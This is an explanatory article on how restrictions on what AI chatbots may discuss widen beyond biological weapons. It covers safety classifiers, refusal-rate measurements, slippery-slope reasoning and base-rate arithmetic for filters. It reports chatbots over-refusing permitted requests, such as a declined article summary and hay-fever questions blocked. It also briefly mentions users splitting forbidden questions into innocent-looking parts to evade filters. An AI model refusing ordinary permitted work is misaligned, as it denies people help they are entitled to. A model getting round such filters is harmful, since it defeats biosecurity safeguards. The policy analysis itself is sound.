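# Scope creep in restrictions on what AI models may discuss, from biological weapons to financial stability and public health

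## What counts as scope creep in a restriction on an AI model?

Companies and governments restrict what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can discuss. A *topic restriction* is any rule or mechanism that stops a model from discussing a subject or makes it answer less fully. *Scope creep* is the widening of a restriction beyond the harm that its makers first gave as the reason for it. Restrictions on biological weapons have the broadest support, and even critics of content rules for chatbots tend to accept them. But these critics worry that a restriction that begins with weapons will spread to ordinary science, medicine, finance and politics.

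The idea of scope creep predates chatbots. American newspapers began to write of "mission creep" in 1993, during the United Nations operation in Somalia, and scholars of surveillance use "function creep" for a system's expansion past its original purpose. Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep*, observes that hundreds of publications a year use the term as a criticism, but hardly anyone has studied why authors call one expansion creep and another innovation. Koops's definition, which an essay from the AI Now Institute quotes, is "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a system properly does. This definition fits restrictions on AI models. The change can be imperceptible because a refusal doesn't show when the restriction began, so a user can't tell whether the model would have answered the same question last month. It is contestable because people can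 reasonably disagree about whether the model should have answered.

### The layers of restriction

A farmer, a nurse or a virologist might ask how a bird flu virus such as H5N1 spreads between mammals, and so might someone who hoped to start a pandemic. Such knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Restrictions can apply to the question at six layers, which different people control.

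Legislatures and regulators can restrict discussion of a subject without naming it. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller argues that laws ordering online platforms to improve their "design" or "risk mitigation" often push companies to take down lawful speech. Keller grants that some design laws leave speech alone, and that it can be hard to tell which ones do. The argument concerns social media, but a chatbot company would face the same problem. A duty to mitigate biological risk would not mention bird flu, so the company's lawyers would have to decide whether it covered the H5N1 question.

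A *usage policy* is a company's published list of what users may not do with its models. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) point out in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* that constitutional and human-rights guarantees of free expression do not usually bind companies, so companies can largely set their own rules. The two authors read the policies of six chatbots as of January 8, 2024, and judged the rules on disinformation, misinformation and hate speech too vague and too broad by the standards of human-rights law. That law's three-part test requires a limit on expression to be clearly written, legitimate in aim, and necessary and proportionate. A loosely worded policy against harmful health information might cover the H5N1 question, which a policy against making biological weapons does not.

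The developer also chooses the text a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material on dual-use biology from training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They used a language model to compile key terms from 24,453 documents, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In a milder version, a second AI system reviewed the matches from the final phase and classified nearly half of them as outside the restricted category, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

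O'Brien and colleagues checked the filter with a public test that includes a question about mutations seen when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammalian model. That question was close to the experiment's target. The test's designers chose harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so wrong answers from a filtered model count as a success. Such a model lacks the knowledge rather than refusing to share it, but it can still work with the same facts if a user or a search tool supplies them.

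After this first stage, the developer trains the model on examples of good replies, including refusals. OpenAI explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it trains its models to give the general public high-level insight into virology, immunology and genetic engineering, but to withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems in those fields. Under that rule, the model answers the H5N1 question in general terms and gives no protocol.

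A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the answer falls into a prohibited class. OpenAI gives "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment" as an example of help that it restricts this way. Anthropic often uses a *fallback*, handing the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's help page for its most capable public models, lists virology among the subjects that may trigger the switch. A user who asks about H5N1 may therefore get an answer from the weaker Opus 5, with a notice. The classifier also checks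 attached files and search results, so an uploaded article can trigger it even when the typed question would not.

The business that builds a model into its own product controls the last layer, through standing instructions that the user normally does not see. A bank's assistant might decline the H5N1 question because the bank wants it to talk about accounts. To the user, this refusal can look like any other. For *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a published report and a magazine article on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot declined twice, some time apart, and cited blocked content without naming who had blocked it, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok produced summaries. El Touny suspects that the developer blocked it, but one user's screenshots cannot confirm this.

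### Why biological weapons became the model case

Using a chatbot to engineer a pandemic could do more damage than almost any other misuse of one, and hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the most dangerous details. Biomedical research runs to tens of millions of published articles. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) stress in *BioTIER* that only a tiny fraction of it deals with obtaining dangerous pathogens, getting around biosecurity measures and the like. Restricting that fraction does not affect most users.

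The case also depends on *uplift*, the help a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what other sources already give, and the evidence on this is less settled. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (July 2025) explains that the company was switching on its biology safeguards although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. A randomized trial that Marshall and colleagues summarize found no statistically significant overall uplift for novices who used mid-2025 models in virology-related laboratory work. There were signs of help on individual steps, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's much stronger Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. This is compatible with the trial's result because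 the models differ, but it comes from a company's assessment of its own product.

Even in this case, only part of the subject needs restricting. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, wrote 542 test prompts and sorted them into 249 that a model should refuse to answer for nearly everyone, 149 on dual-use research that it should answer for verified scientists, and 144 that it should always answer. In this scheme, a model should give anyone general facts about how influenza passes between mammals, give verified scientists detailed methods for passaging a virus (growing it through a series of hosts or cultures), and refuse nearly everyone an assessment of an engineered strain's pandemic potential. A person can move from the general facts to the restricted assessment in a few follow-up questions.

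### Four changes that look alike

A user who complains that a chatbot "won't talk about viruses any more" could be describing any of four changes, which have different causes and leave different records.

| Change | What happens to the H5N1 question | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A new subject is added | The company restricted only weapons; now it restricts infectious disease as well | Dated policy texts, compared side by side |
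| The line moves within a subject | Virology was already restricted; general answers about transmission used to pass and now do not | The same prompts, run again at intervals |
| A filter makes errors under an unchanged rule | The rule allows the question, but the classifier flags it | Error rates, above all the share of harmless requests blocked |
| The subject is open to some users and closed to others | A verified laboratory gets a full answer and a student gets a fallback | Access terms, and the rules for flagged accounts |

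The addition of a new subject to a restriction is easiest to document when the company announces it. In December 2023, for instance, Google announced that it would limit the election-related questions its chatbot could answer before the 2024 American presidential election. Policy texts may not show such additions, because a company can apply a vague rule to a new subject without changing the rule's wording. The change is then visible only in the model's behavior.

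Repeated tests can detect changes in a restriction that the texts don't show. Marshall and colleagues put their prompts to four leading models in May 2026 and again, under the same model names, on July 2, ten times per prompt. On the prompts that a model should not answer for the general public, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. The rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and stayed at about 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from the filter in Google's interface, but almost all of them did in July, which suggests that the change was in that layer.

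For each of the four models, the share of harmless prompts answered changed by no more than about two percentage points between rounds. Google had made its restriction stricter, but on requests that biosecurity specialists had already marked as dangerous or dual-use. That change stayed within the restriction's original purpose, although a count of refusals alone would have made it look like scope creep.

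Filter errors need separate treatment because nobody has decided to restrict a topic. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases, would also flag harmless requests (*false positives*) more often during routine coding. Outsiders often cannot tell an error from a deliberate restriction. SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2%. OpenAI may have changed what it intends to block, or the new safeguards may make more errors near the old boundary. Some false positives are deliberate, however. Companies may keep a *safety margin*, blocking some probably harmless requests so as to miss fewer harmful ones.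 Anthropic did this on a large scale when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

Access terms can change who gets an answer without changing the list of restricted subjects. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions receive more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though weaponization stays blocked for them too. Applicants need a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety controls and intended use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also make Astra refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Developers can build different levels of access into the models themselves. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that gathers hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model, so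 that the developer can keep that part in a version for trusted users and remove it from another. An average refusal rate across all users would hide these differences.

### The standard for judging a widening

Testing for scope creep requires a dated restriction and the harm its makers gave as the reason for it. The restriction has crept if people later get no answer, or a poorer one, to requests it did not originally affect, and the original harm does not apply to those requests. By this definition, a restriction that was too broad from the start has not crept. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama draw a similar contrast, saying that social media companies began permissive and tightened over the years, whereas chatbot companies chose "sanitized" models straight away.

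A restriction can creep in this sense and still be justified, because a new capability can create a new danger. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Restrictions that would have been pointless on a weaker model make sense on this one. OpenAI also published grounds for them, including an outside laboratory's finding that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard attack challenges, while its predecessor solved 34.

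The test for any widened restriction is therefore whether the stated reason, and the evidence for it, widened too. Nothing in the technology forces anyone to apply this test. The AI Now Institute's essay objects to treating function creep as an exception, because algorithmic systems are made so that people can expand what they do. Safety classifiers partly fit this description. OpenAI already uses the same two-stage design for biology and cybersecurity, and a company with such a system can extend it to another subject without building a new one.

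Suppose a company stops answering the H5N1 question. If its tests have shown that the new model can coach a beginner through work with live virus, and that general answers about transmission are a real part of that help, the company has new evidence to support the wider restriction, and outsiders can argue about whether it is good enough. If the company still cites biological weapons but has learned nothing new about them, and the model no longer answers because a filter blocks the word "pathogen" or because an official finds talk of pandemics unwelcome, the restriction now goes beyond its stated reason.

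## When is a slippery-slope argument sound?

A *slippery-slope argument* is an argument against a first step on the ground that it makes a later, worse step more likely. Someone can make this argument without objecting to the first step itself. A doctor might be glad that a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow anthrax, but still oppose the rule against explaining it for fear that the company will later stop the chatbot from discussing vaccine side effects.

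*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, divides a slippery-slope argument into three parts: an initial decision that seems acceptable, a later decision that clearly is not, and a process through which the first makes the second more likely. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Slippery Slopes* (1985), called the two decisions the "instant case" and the "danger case". In public debate people often name the two cases but leave out the process, so listeners can't judge how likely the first is to lead to the second.

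In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will make a decision you oppose. The link can be legal or psychological, and the slide can take one jump or many small steps. The involvement of other people is essential to this definition. With AI restrictions, the biosecurity specialists who ask for a weapons filter will probably not be the executives or officials who later decide what else it should cover.

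### Logical and causal versions

The logical version of the argument is that no principle separates the first step from the last. On this view, if a company may block a question about engineering a virus, it cannot consistently answer one about how viruses mutate, and then it cannot consistently answer one about how they spread. The reasoning resembles the ancient sorites paradox. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, someone who keeps taking grains must eventually call a single grain a heap.

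Rizzo and Whitman illustrate this by placing all possible cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for acting and 0 the clearest case for not acting. Decision-makers follow precedent, and they treat two cases as alike if they lie less than 0.1 apart. They act on a case at 0.95, then on one at 0.90 because it resembles the first, then on one at 0.85. Seventeen steps from the first case, they act on one at 0.10. For a chatbot filter, 0.95 might be a request for help in making a virus more contagious, and 0.10 a schoolchild's question about flu. The decision-makers' mistake is to assume that because neighboring cases are alike, all the cases in the chain are alike.

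A company can avoid the mistake by choosing a cutoff and keeping to it, even if the exact place is arbitrary. Drivers can obey a speed limit of 50 even though 51 is hardly more dangerous. The same decision-makers could also reason in the opposite direction, starting with the flu question, which they should plainly answer, and moving by equally small steps to answering the request for a more contagious virus. The logical version therefore doesn't favor opponents of a restriction over its supporters.

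The lack of a logical barrier isn't enough to make a slippery slope dangerous. The American federal taxing power would in theory allow an income tax of 100%, but nobody has an incentive to impose one, so the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist sees no danger in that possibility. A slope can also be dangerous when there is a good logical barrier. Volokh asks whether other citizens, judges or legislators are likely to draw the line where you would, regardless of where a careful thinker could defend drawing it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Volokh cites, similarly argued that social pressures prevent some reasonable distinctions from lasting.

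The causal version, in which the first step changes the conditions under which people consider the next, is therefore the one that matters for a decision. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette concentrates on causal arguments partly because people may take the later steps even after someone has shown that the logic is faulty. The two versions overlap in practice. The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished four types of slippery-slope argument, based on vague terms, precedent, causes, or a combination of these. A vague term such as "harmful" can have causal effects because people who are unsure what it means copy earlier decisions.

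### How much the first step adds

The end of a slippery slope can be unlikely even when each step would probably follow from the one before. Suppose a company is deciding whether to filter questions about making biological weapons. A critic predicts that the company will then extend the filter in four steps: to all laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, to virology, to infectious disease in general, and finally to any statement that conflicts with official health advice. If each step has a 0.7 chance once the company has taken the one before (a number chosen only for illustration), the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24.

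The company might have reached the same end state without the weapons filter, for instance because a government ordered it to follow official health advice. If the chance of that was 0.10, and the total chance with the filter is 0.24, the filter adds 0.14. Only this added chance counts against the filter, and the company should multiply it by the harm of the end state and compare the result with the filter's benefit. If the end state would do 50 units of harm, the filter adds 7 units of expected harm, so it is worth having if it prevents more than 7.

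The answer is very sensitive to the guess about each step:

| Chance of each step | Chance of the end state with the filter | Change from a 0.10 chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | +0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | +0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | +0.56 |

Raising the assumed probability of a typical step from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the estimated risk added by the filter ten times larger. If the probability is below about 0.56 per step, the filter makes the end state less likely. This could happen if a narrow rule satisfied a public that would otherwise have demanded a broad one.

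Critics of a first step often neglect the harm that refusing it could do. Volokh notes that a full analysis must cover any bad consequences of refusal, which may include the outcome the critics fear. If a chatbot without a filter helped someone carry out an attack, a frightened legislature might restrict far more of biology than the filter would have. Societies also knowingly accept some slippery slopes. People want police even though a police force can grow into a police state, as has happened in some places.

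One objection is that people can take the good first step now and refuse the bad one later. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, since the slippery-slope argument seems to assume that future decision-makers can't refuse. They reply that the first decision can change the costs and benefits of the later one, and that different people make the two decisions. A second objection is that a foreseeable bad result should already count against the first step, so that step was never attractive. Rizzo and Whitman agree that it should count, but people often overlook distant consequences, and the argument is useful because it draws attention to them.

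These replies show that a slippery-slope argument can be valid, but they don't show that any particular one is strong. Schauer, quoted by The Incidental Economist, thought that many slippery-slope claims were widely exaggerated and deserved skepticism. LaFollette adds that people find such arguments persuasive even when the details are vague or missing. In *Slippery Slope June*, on his blog, Volokh complains about both people who think the phrase settles an issue and people who reject every such argument as a fallacy. Asking exactly how the first step would affect the people who decide on the next one helps avoid both mistakes.

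### Lower costs

A first step can make a later one cheaper. Suppose a company considers filtering disputed health claims. The filter would be worth 6 to the company, but building a classifier system from scratch would cost 10, so it declines. It then builds a system for biological weapons, because that is worth far more than 10. Extending the finished system to health claims costs only 2, so the company goes ahead, even though the health filter is worth no more to it than before.

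Volokh works through a similar case with police cameras on street lamps. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but that 30% of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56%. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so the full 60% who want it vote for it and it passes. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least.

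This mechanism works only if the cost of building the system was the obstacle. Much of the cost of a chatbot filter recurs, because wrongly refused customers go elsewhere. If the filter on health claims would also lose the company 5 in goodwill, the extension costs 7 in all, and the company still declines even though it already owns a system. Experience with a first step can also make a second more or less likely. Volokh points out that a government learns from running a limited program how to run a larger one, but if the limited program fails, voters may become more skeptical of the larger one. A clumsy weapons filter that annoyed biology students might discourage a company from filtering more subjects.

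A first step can also raise the benefit of the next. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of public health care. Once taxpayers pay for each other's illnesses, they save money if the government regulates what people eat, and some who disliked such rules may come to support them. Similarly, a company that advertises its chatbot as safe could benefit more from filtering additional subjects, because each embarrassing answer on an unfiltered subject would do more damage to its reputation.

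### Equal treatment and enforcement

A compromise can be unstable because some people would rather have either extreme. Volokh illustrates this with school vouchers, which parents can spend on private schools. The choice is between no vouchers, vouchers for secular schools only, and vouchers for all schools, including religious ones. Volokh supposes that changing the law takes 55% of the vote and that voters have these preferences:

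| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No vouchers | Secular only | All schools |
| 20% | No vouchers | All schools | Secular only |
| 20% | Secular only | No vouchers | All schools |
| 10% | Secular only | All schools | No vouchers |
| 10% | All schools | No vouchers | Secular only |
| 30% | All schools | Secular only | No vouchers |

A direct move from no vouchers to vouchers for all schools gets 50% of the vote and fails. A move to vouchers for secular schools only gets 60% and passes. A second move, to vouchers for all schools, also gets 60%, because it now attracts the 20% who preferred no vouchers but would rather fund all schools than leave religious ones out. Going back to no vouchers gets only 50%, so the new law stays. As with the cameras, no voter has changed their opinions.

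Demands for equal treatment could widen a chatbot filter. If a company refuses to help with biological weapons, people whose families have been harmed by suicide or fraud may ask why it doesn't protect them too. Some staff who would have preferred no filter might find it hard to defend one that protects only some victims. Volokh calls the less admirable form of this demand "censorship envy". One of his real examples is the argument that a country that bans obscenity has no principled reason to allow Nazi advocacy.

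American courts had resisted such arguments when Volokh wrote, so a line can hold against them. It holds if enough decision-makers believe that the two cases really differ. This favors a filter on biological weapons, because someone who accepts it due to the scale of the harm can consistently refuse to extend it to bad investment advice. If the company says only that some answers are "harmful", the demand for equal treatment is much harder to refuse.

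The need to enforce a rule can have the same effect. In another of Volokh's examples, voters who would rather keep marijuana legal support harsh enforcement once it is banned, because they dislike seeing people ignore the law. Volokh overlooked this risk when he published a defense of red-light cameras that photograph drivers. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear hats and sunglasses to hide their faces, and that lawmakers might then start fining the car's owner, whoever was driving. Users of a filtered chatbot can similarly split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. The company then has to choose between a filter that is easy to evade and a stricter one that blocks those parts too. Even people who never wanted a filter may prefer the stricter one because it works.

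Two sensible decisions can also combine into a result that hardly anyone wanted. Rizzo and Whitman describe voters who approve generous welfare by 51% and then, given generous welfare, approve tighter immigration rules by a different 51%. Yet 98% would have preferred the original situation to the two policies together. Something similar could happen at a chatbot company. If one team decides that only verified scientists may discuss certain experiments, and another decides to protect privacy by not checking anyone's identity, then nobody can discuss the experiments.

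### Changed attitudes

People also learn from rules what they ought to think. Volokh gives the example of someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote except that it is illegal. If this person thinks Congress is right about 70% of the time, they can reasonably infer that peyote is probably dangerous. Such reasoning saves effort, and it can lead people to support other laws that seem to rest on the same principle. Similarly, a user who sees every major chatbot refuse a subject may conclude that chatbots shouldn't discuss it.

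People may remember a principle as broader than it was. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialed. One of its three main reasons was that callers knew the telephone company kept such records. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, both sides discussed the decision but left out that reason, which did not fit the internet. People could simplify the reason for a weapons filter in the same way, from "a chatbot should not give real help to someone planning mass murder" to "a chatbot should not discuss dangerous things", which could include a run on a bank.

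Volokh adds two ways people can misjudge the next step. First, they tend to prefer the middle option. In an experiment he describes, 50% of people choosing between a cheap and a mid-priced camera took the mid-priced one, but 72% took it when the researchers added an expensive third. Similarly, once a narrow restriction is in place, a broader one can look like the moderate choice between it and something broader still. Second, people can wrongly credit a restriction with success. Biological attacks are rare, so a company that installs a filter will almost certainly see no attack in the following year. It may conclude that the filter worked and that a larger one would work better, although there would probably have been no attack without it.

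Volokh expects this mechanism to be strongest where people have no firm opinions, trust the institution that made the rule, and think the subject needs experts. He calls these conjectures unproven but plausible. Most people have no firm opinions about biosecurity and think it needs experts. The same isn't true of partisan politics, so a filter on pathogens seems unlikely to change what committed voters think a chatbot should say about a candidate.

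A change of attitude may also be an improvement. Rizzo and Whitman discuss the objection that a slippery-slope argument favors today's values over those of future people, who may know better. They answer that people today can still care which values their decisions will encourage. Volokh suggests a more practical test, under which the risk of a slide is a weak reason to object if you suspect that your own dislike of the later step is mistaken and that experience with the first step would probably change your mind along with everyone else's.

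### Experiments on widening categories

People may apply a rule more broadly over time without noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this in seven experiments. In the first, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in stages to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgments hardly changed.

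Neither warnings nor cash incentives prevented the shift. In the second experiment, with 39 students, the researchers told the affected group that blue dots would become less common. In the third, with 91, they told some students to judge consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The shift still appeared in every group that saw blue dots become rare. It also appeared in an experiment with 37 students, whether the share of blue dots fell suddenly or gradually. In another experiment, with 22 students, the researchers instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some, and those students became less willing to call a dot blue.

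The last two experiments used judgments closer to those of a safety reviewer. Forty-eight students rated 800 computer-generated faces as threatening or not. When threatening faces became rare, they began to rate milder ones as threatening. Another group played ethics board members and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

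A company that stops most blatant requests for weapons help might recreate the experiments' conditions for its own reviewers. They would now see mostly borderline requests, and might start to classify a question about vaccine strains as a weapons question. The experiments do not show that this happens, since they tested students judging dots for a single session, not trained staff with written rules. A classifier with fixed settings gives the same request the same score however rare dangerous requests become, so any drift in its scores would have to come from the people who label its training examples or revise its rules.

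Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast these results with a large body of work, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. In those tasks, rarity makes people less willing to say that an ambiguous item is a target. A reviewer looking for a weapons request among thousands of ordinary ones may therefore become too lenient. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, and a company could find out by slipping the same test requests into its reviewers' work at intervals.

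The meanings of words can also widen over decades, which the psychologist Nick Haslam calls "concept creep". Levari and colleagues cite his work on the expansion of concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and addiction. They add the example of "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion and which can now include making too little eye contact. Critics see such changes as political correctness, while others think society has started to notice real harms. Levari and colleagues take no side. For a chatbot rule, this disagreement matters less than the change in meaning. A company that promises to block "harmful" content may block more each year because its staff and the public have come to count more things as harm, even if nobody has proposed a new restriction.

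### Small changes

People let small changes pass that they would resist if they were made all at once. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-caliber rifles, which few people own. Most voters would not take the time to form an opinion. Some would defer to institutions they usually trust, and some who disliked the ban would keep quiet to avoid looking like extremists. Journalists would rather report a new policy than the sixth step in an old one. A company would make headlines if it suddenly stopped its chatbot from discussing infectious disease, but it might not if it removed one subtopic with each of ten updates.

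This mechanism can loosen restrictions as easily as tighten them, because voters who defer to institutions on small matters will accept small changes in either direction. The outcome therefore depends on what those institutions want. Small changes also matter more to some people than to others. A virologist who uses a chatbot every day will notice the loss of a subtopic that the public overlooks, and committed minorities often win in politics when the majority doesn't care. Outsiders could repeatedly ask models the same questions to measure the total effect of changes that are individually too small to attract attention.

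### Political momentum and political power

A victory makes a movement look strong. Legislators rarely know how many votes they will gain or lose by supporting a bill, so they judge a movement by its recent record. When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, said the gun lobby had lost its grip on Congress, and supporters began planning further measures. If a legislature required weapons filters over the objections of AI companies, members who had feared those companies might decide they were less powerful and become willing to vote for rules on health or financial information too, even if their opinion of those rules had not changed.

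Volokh concludes that it can be rational to oppose a modest proposal because of who supports it. A voter who has no time to study a bill on chatbots may still know that its sponsors want much broader controls. Volokh admits that judging proposals this way can make debate nastier. To avoid the problem, he suggests combining proposals so that each side wins something. A law that required weapons filters and guaranteed scientists' access to ordinary biology would not make either side look unbeatable.

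A first step can change who has power as well as who seems to have it. In one of Volokh's examples, half of the public owns guns and opposes a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half supports it by 75% to 25%. Overall, 52.5% oppose the ban. If a new training requirement discourages people from buying guns and the share of owners falls to 40%, opposition falls to 47%, even though views within each group haven't changed. Opposition to a chatbot company's restrictions could shrink in the same way. If biologists leave because the chatbot refuses their questions, fewer of the remaining customers will complain when the company restricts the next part of biology.

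### Slopes that run toward fewer restrictions

Exceptions can multiply as easily as restrictions. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who want to follow precedent but feel sympathy for the person in front of them. Only a very compassionate judge makes the first exception, but each exception gives other judges a precedent to cite, so less compassionate ones follow. Similarly, a company that lets a vaccine laboratory past its biology filter may next get requests from a university, then a small start-up, then a student with a good reason. Each applicant resembles the last, so the filter may end up stopping very few people.

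Volokh's most detailed real example is also one of expanding freedom. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients die. They then extended this to patients with unbearable suffering who were not dying, and later to a woman whose suffering came from grief for her two sons. People disagree about whether this was a disaster or progress, but anyone who warns that a weapons filter will expand must also consider that a decision to answer weapons-related questions could expand. Volokh, citing Schauer, acknowledges that either choice can sometimes lead to bad results.

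The philosopher David Enoch turned the argument against its users in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope* (2001). As Volokh reports this kind of objection, a person who accepts one slippery-slope argument will accept the next, and will end by rejecting all government power or all change. This is also a causal claim, so it too needs a mechanism and a probability. It is much weaker against someone who estimates the added risk each time and accepts the first step whenever its benefit exceeds that risk.

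### Conditions that make a slide more likely

Rizzo and Whitman name four conditions that raise the risk of a slippery slope: decision-makers disagree about the theory behind a rule, the theory is vague, the theory is clear but people lack the facts to apply it, or the field's basic principles are so loose that people can easily introduce new theories. A ban on detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious largely avoids the first two conditions, but a ban on "unsafe" health information meets both, since doctors, officials and patients disagree about what is unsafe.

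The third condition is a problem even for well-written rules on biological weapons. The uplift a model gives an attacker is a clear concept but hard to measure. Staff who can't measure it for a new question will probably look at how the company treated similar questions, which starts the chain from 0.95 to 0.10. But precedent need not start such a chain. Whitman (2005) observes in *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent* that precedent can constrain as well as enable. If a company records the questions it has decided to answer, its staff will have precedents for answering as well as for refusing.

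Theory can identify these conditions but not the probability of each step, which is hard to estimate even from history. Governments in England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after requiring owners to register them. Volokh thinks registration probably made this easier, but concedes that nobody can be sure it was a cause. The lack of a slide is just as hard to interpret. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a convincing warning can prevent the events it predicts, so a restriction may have stayed narrow because the slope was never slippery, or because enough people feared that it was.

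## Why does a filter aimed at biological weapons block ordinary biology?

A filter can cover far more than its target from the day a company switches it on, without any gradual expansion. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons. People soon found that the filter also caught questions about hay fever, though nobody at the company had called hay fever dangerous. This happens partly because of how developers build such filters, and partly because dangerous questions are very rare but could lead to very great harm.

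### From written rules to a score

Developers build a safety classifier from a written set of rules. Anthropic calls its set a constitution, which defines what biology Fable 5 may discuss. A rule might allow questions about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and forbid questions about how to make them resistant on purpose. The developers use the rules to create example requests labeled as allowed or forbidden, then train the classifier on these examples.

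The trained classifier scores each new request from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the forbidden examples, and the company blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a question about how mitochondria produce energy scores 0.02, one about how resistance arises scores 0.15, and one about how to create it scores 0.96. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the last question. A company that worries about disguised requests might lower the threshold to 0.1, which also blocks the question about how resistance arises, or to 0.01, which blocks all three. The harmless questions blocked this way make up its safety margin. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless questions but let more dangerous ones through. To reduce both kinds of error, the developers have to improve the scores themselves, usually with clearer rules and better examples.

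Even a classifier with perfect scores could not always tell harmless work from dangerous work, because the two sometimes involve the same steps. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Two people can send the same request with opposite intentions, and a classifier that sees only the request must treat them alike.

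Anthropic defines a false positive as a case where the classifier fires on content outside its scope. If a virologist's harmless question falls inside that scope, blocking it counts as correct. A company can therefore report a low false positive rate while turning away nearly every professional in a field.

Anthropic's Opus 5, like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a two-stage check for cybersecurity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the first stage as a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. If the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the second stage wrongly confirms a fifth of those, the system blocks 1% of harmless requests. But a dangerous request is stopped only if both stages flag it, so each stage must catch about 99.5% of dangerous requests for the pair to catch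 99%.

### Ten dangerous questions in a million

Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000,000 biology questions, 10 of them from someone who wants to build a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block about 10 malicious questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one in every 1,000 blocked questions is malicious.

This result surprises most people, because a filter that is right 99% of the time sounds accurate. The harmless questions outnumber the malicious ones by about 100,000 to 1, so a small error rate among them still produces far more blocks than the filter's successes do. Reducing that error rate helps, but the filter has to become extraordinarily precise before most of its blocks are correct:

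| Share of harmless questions flagged | Harmless questions blocked | Malicious share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

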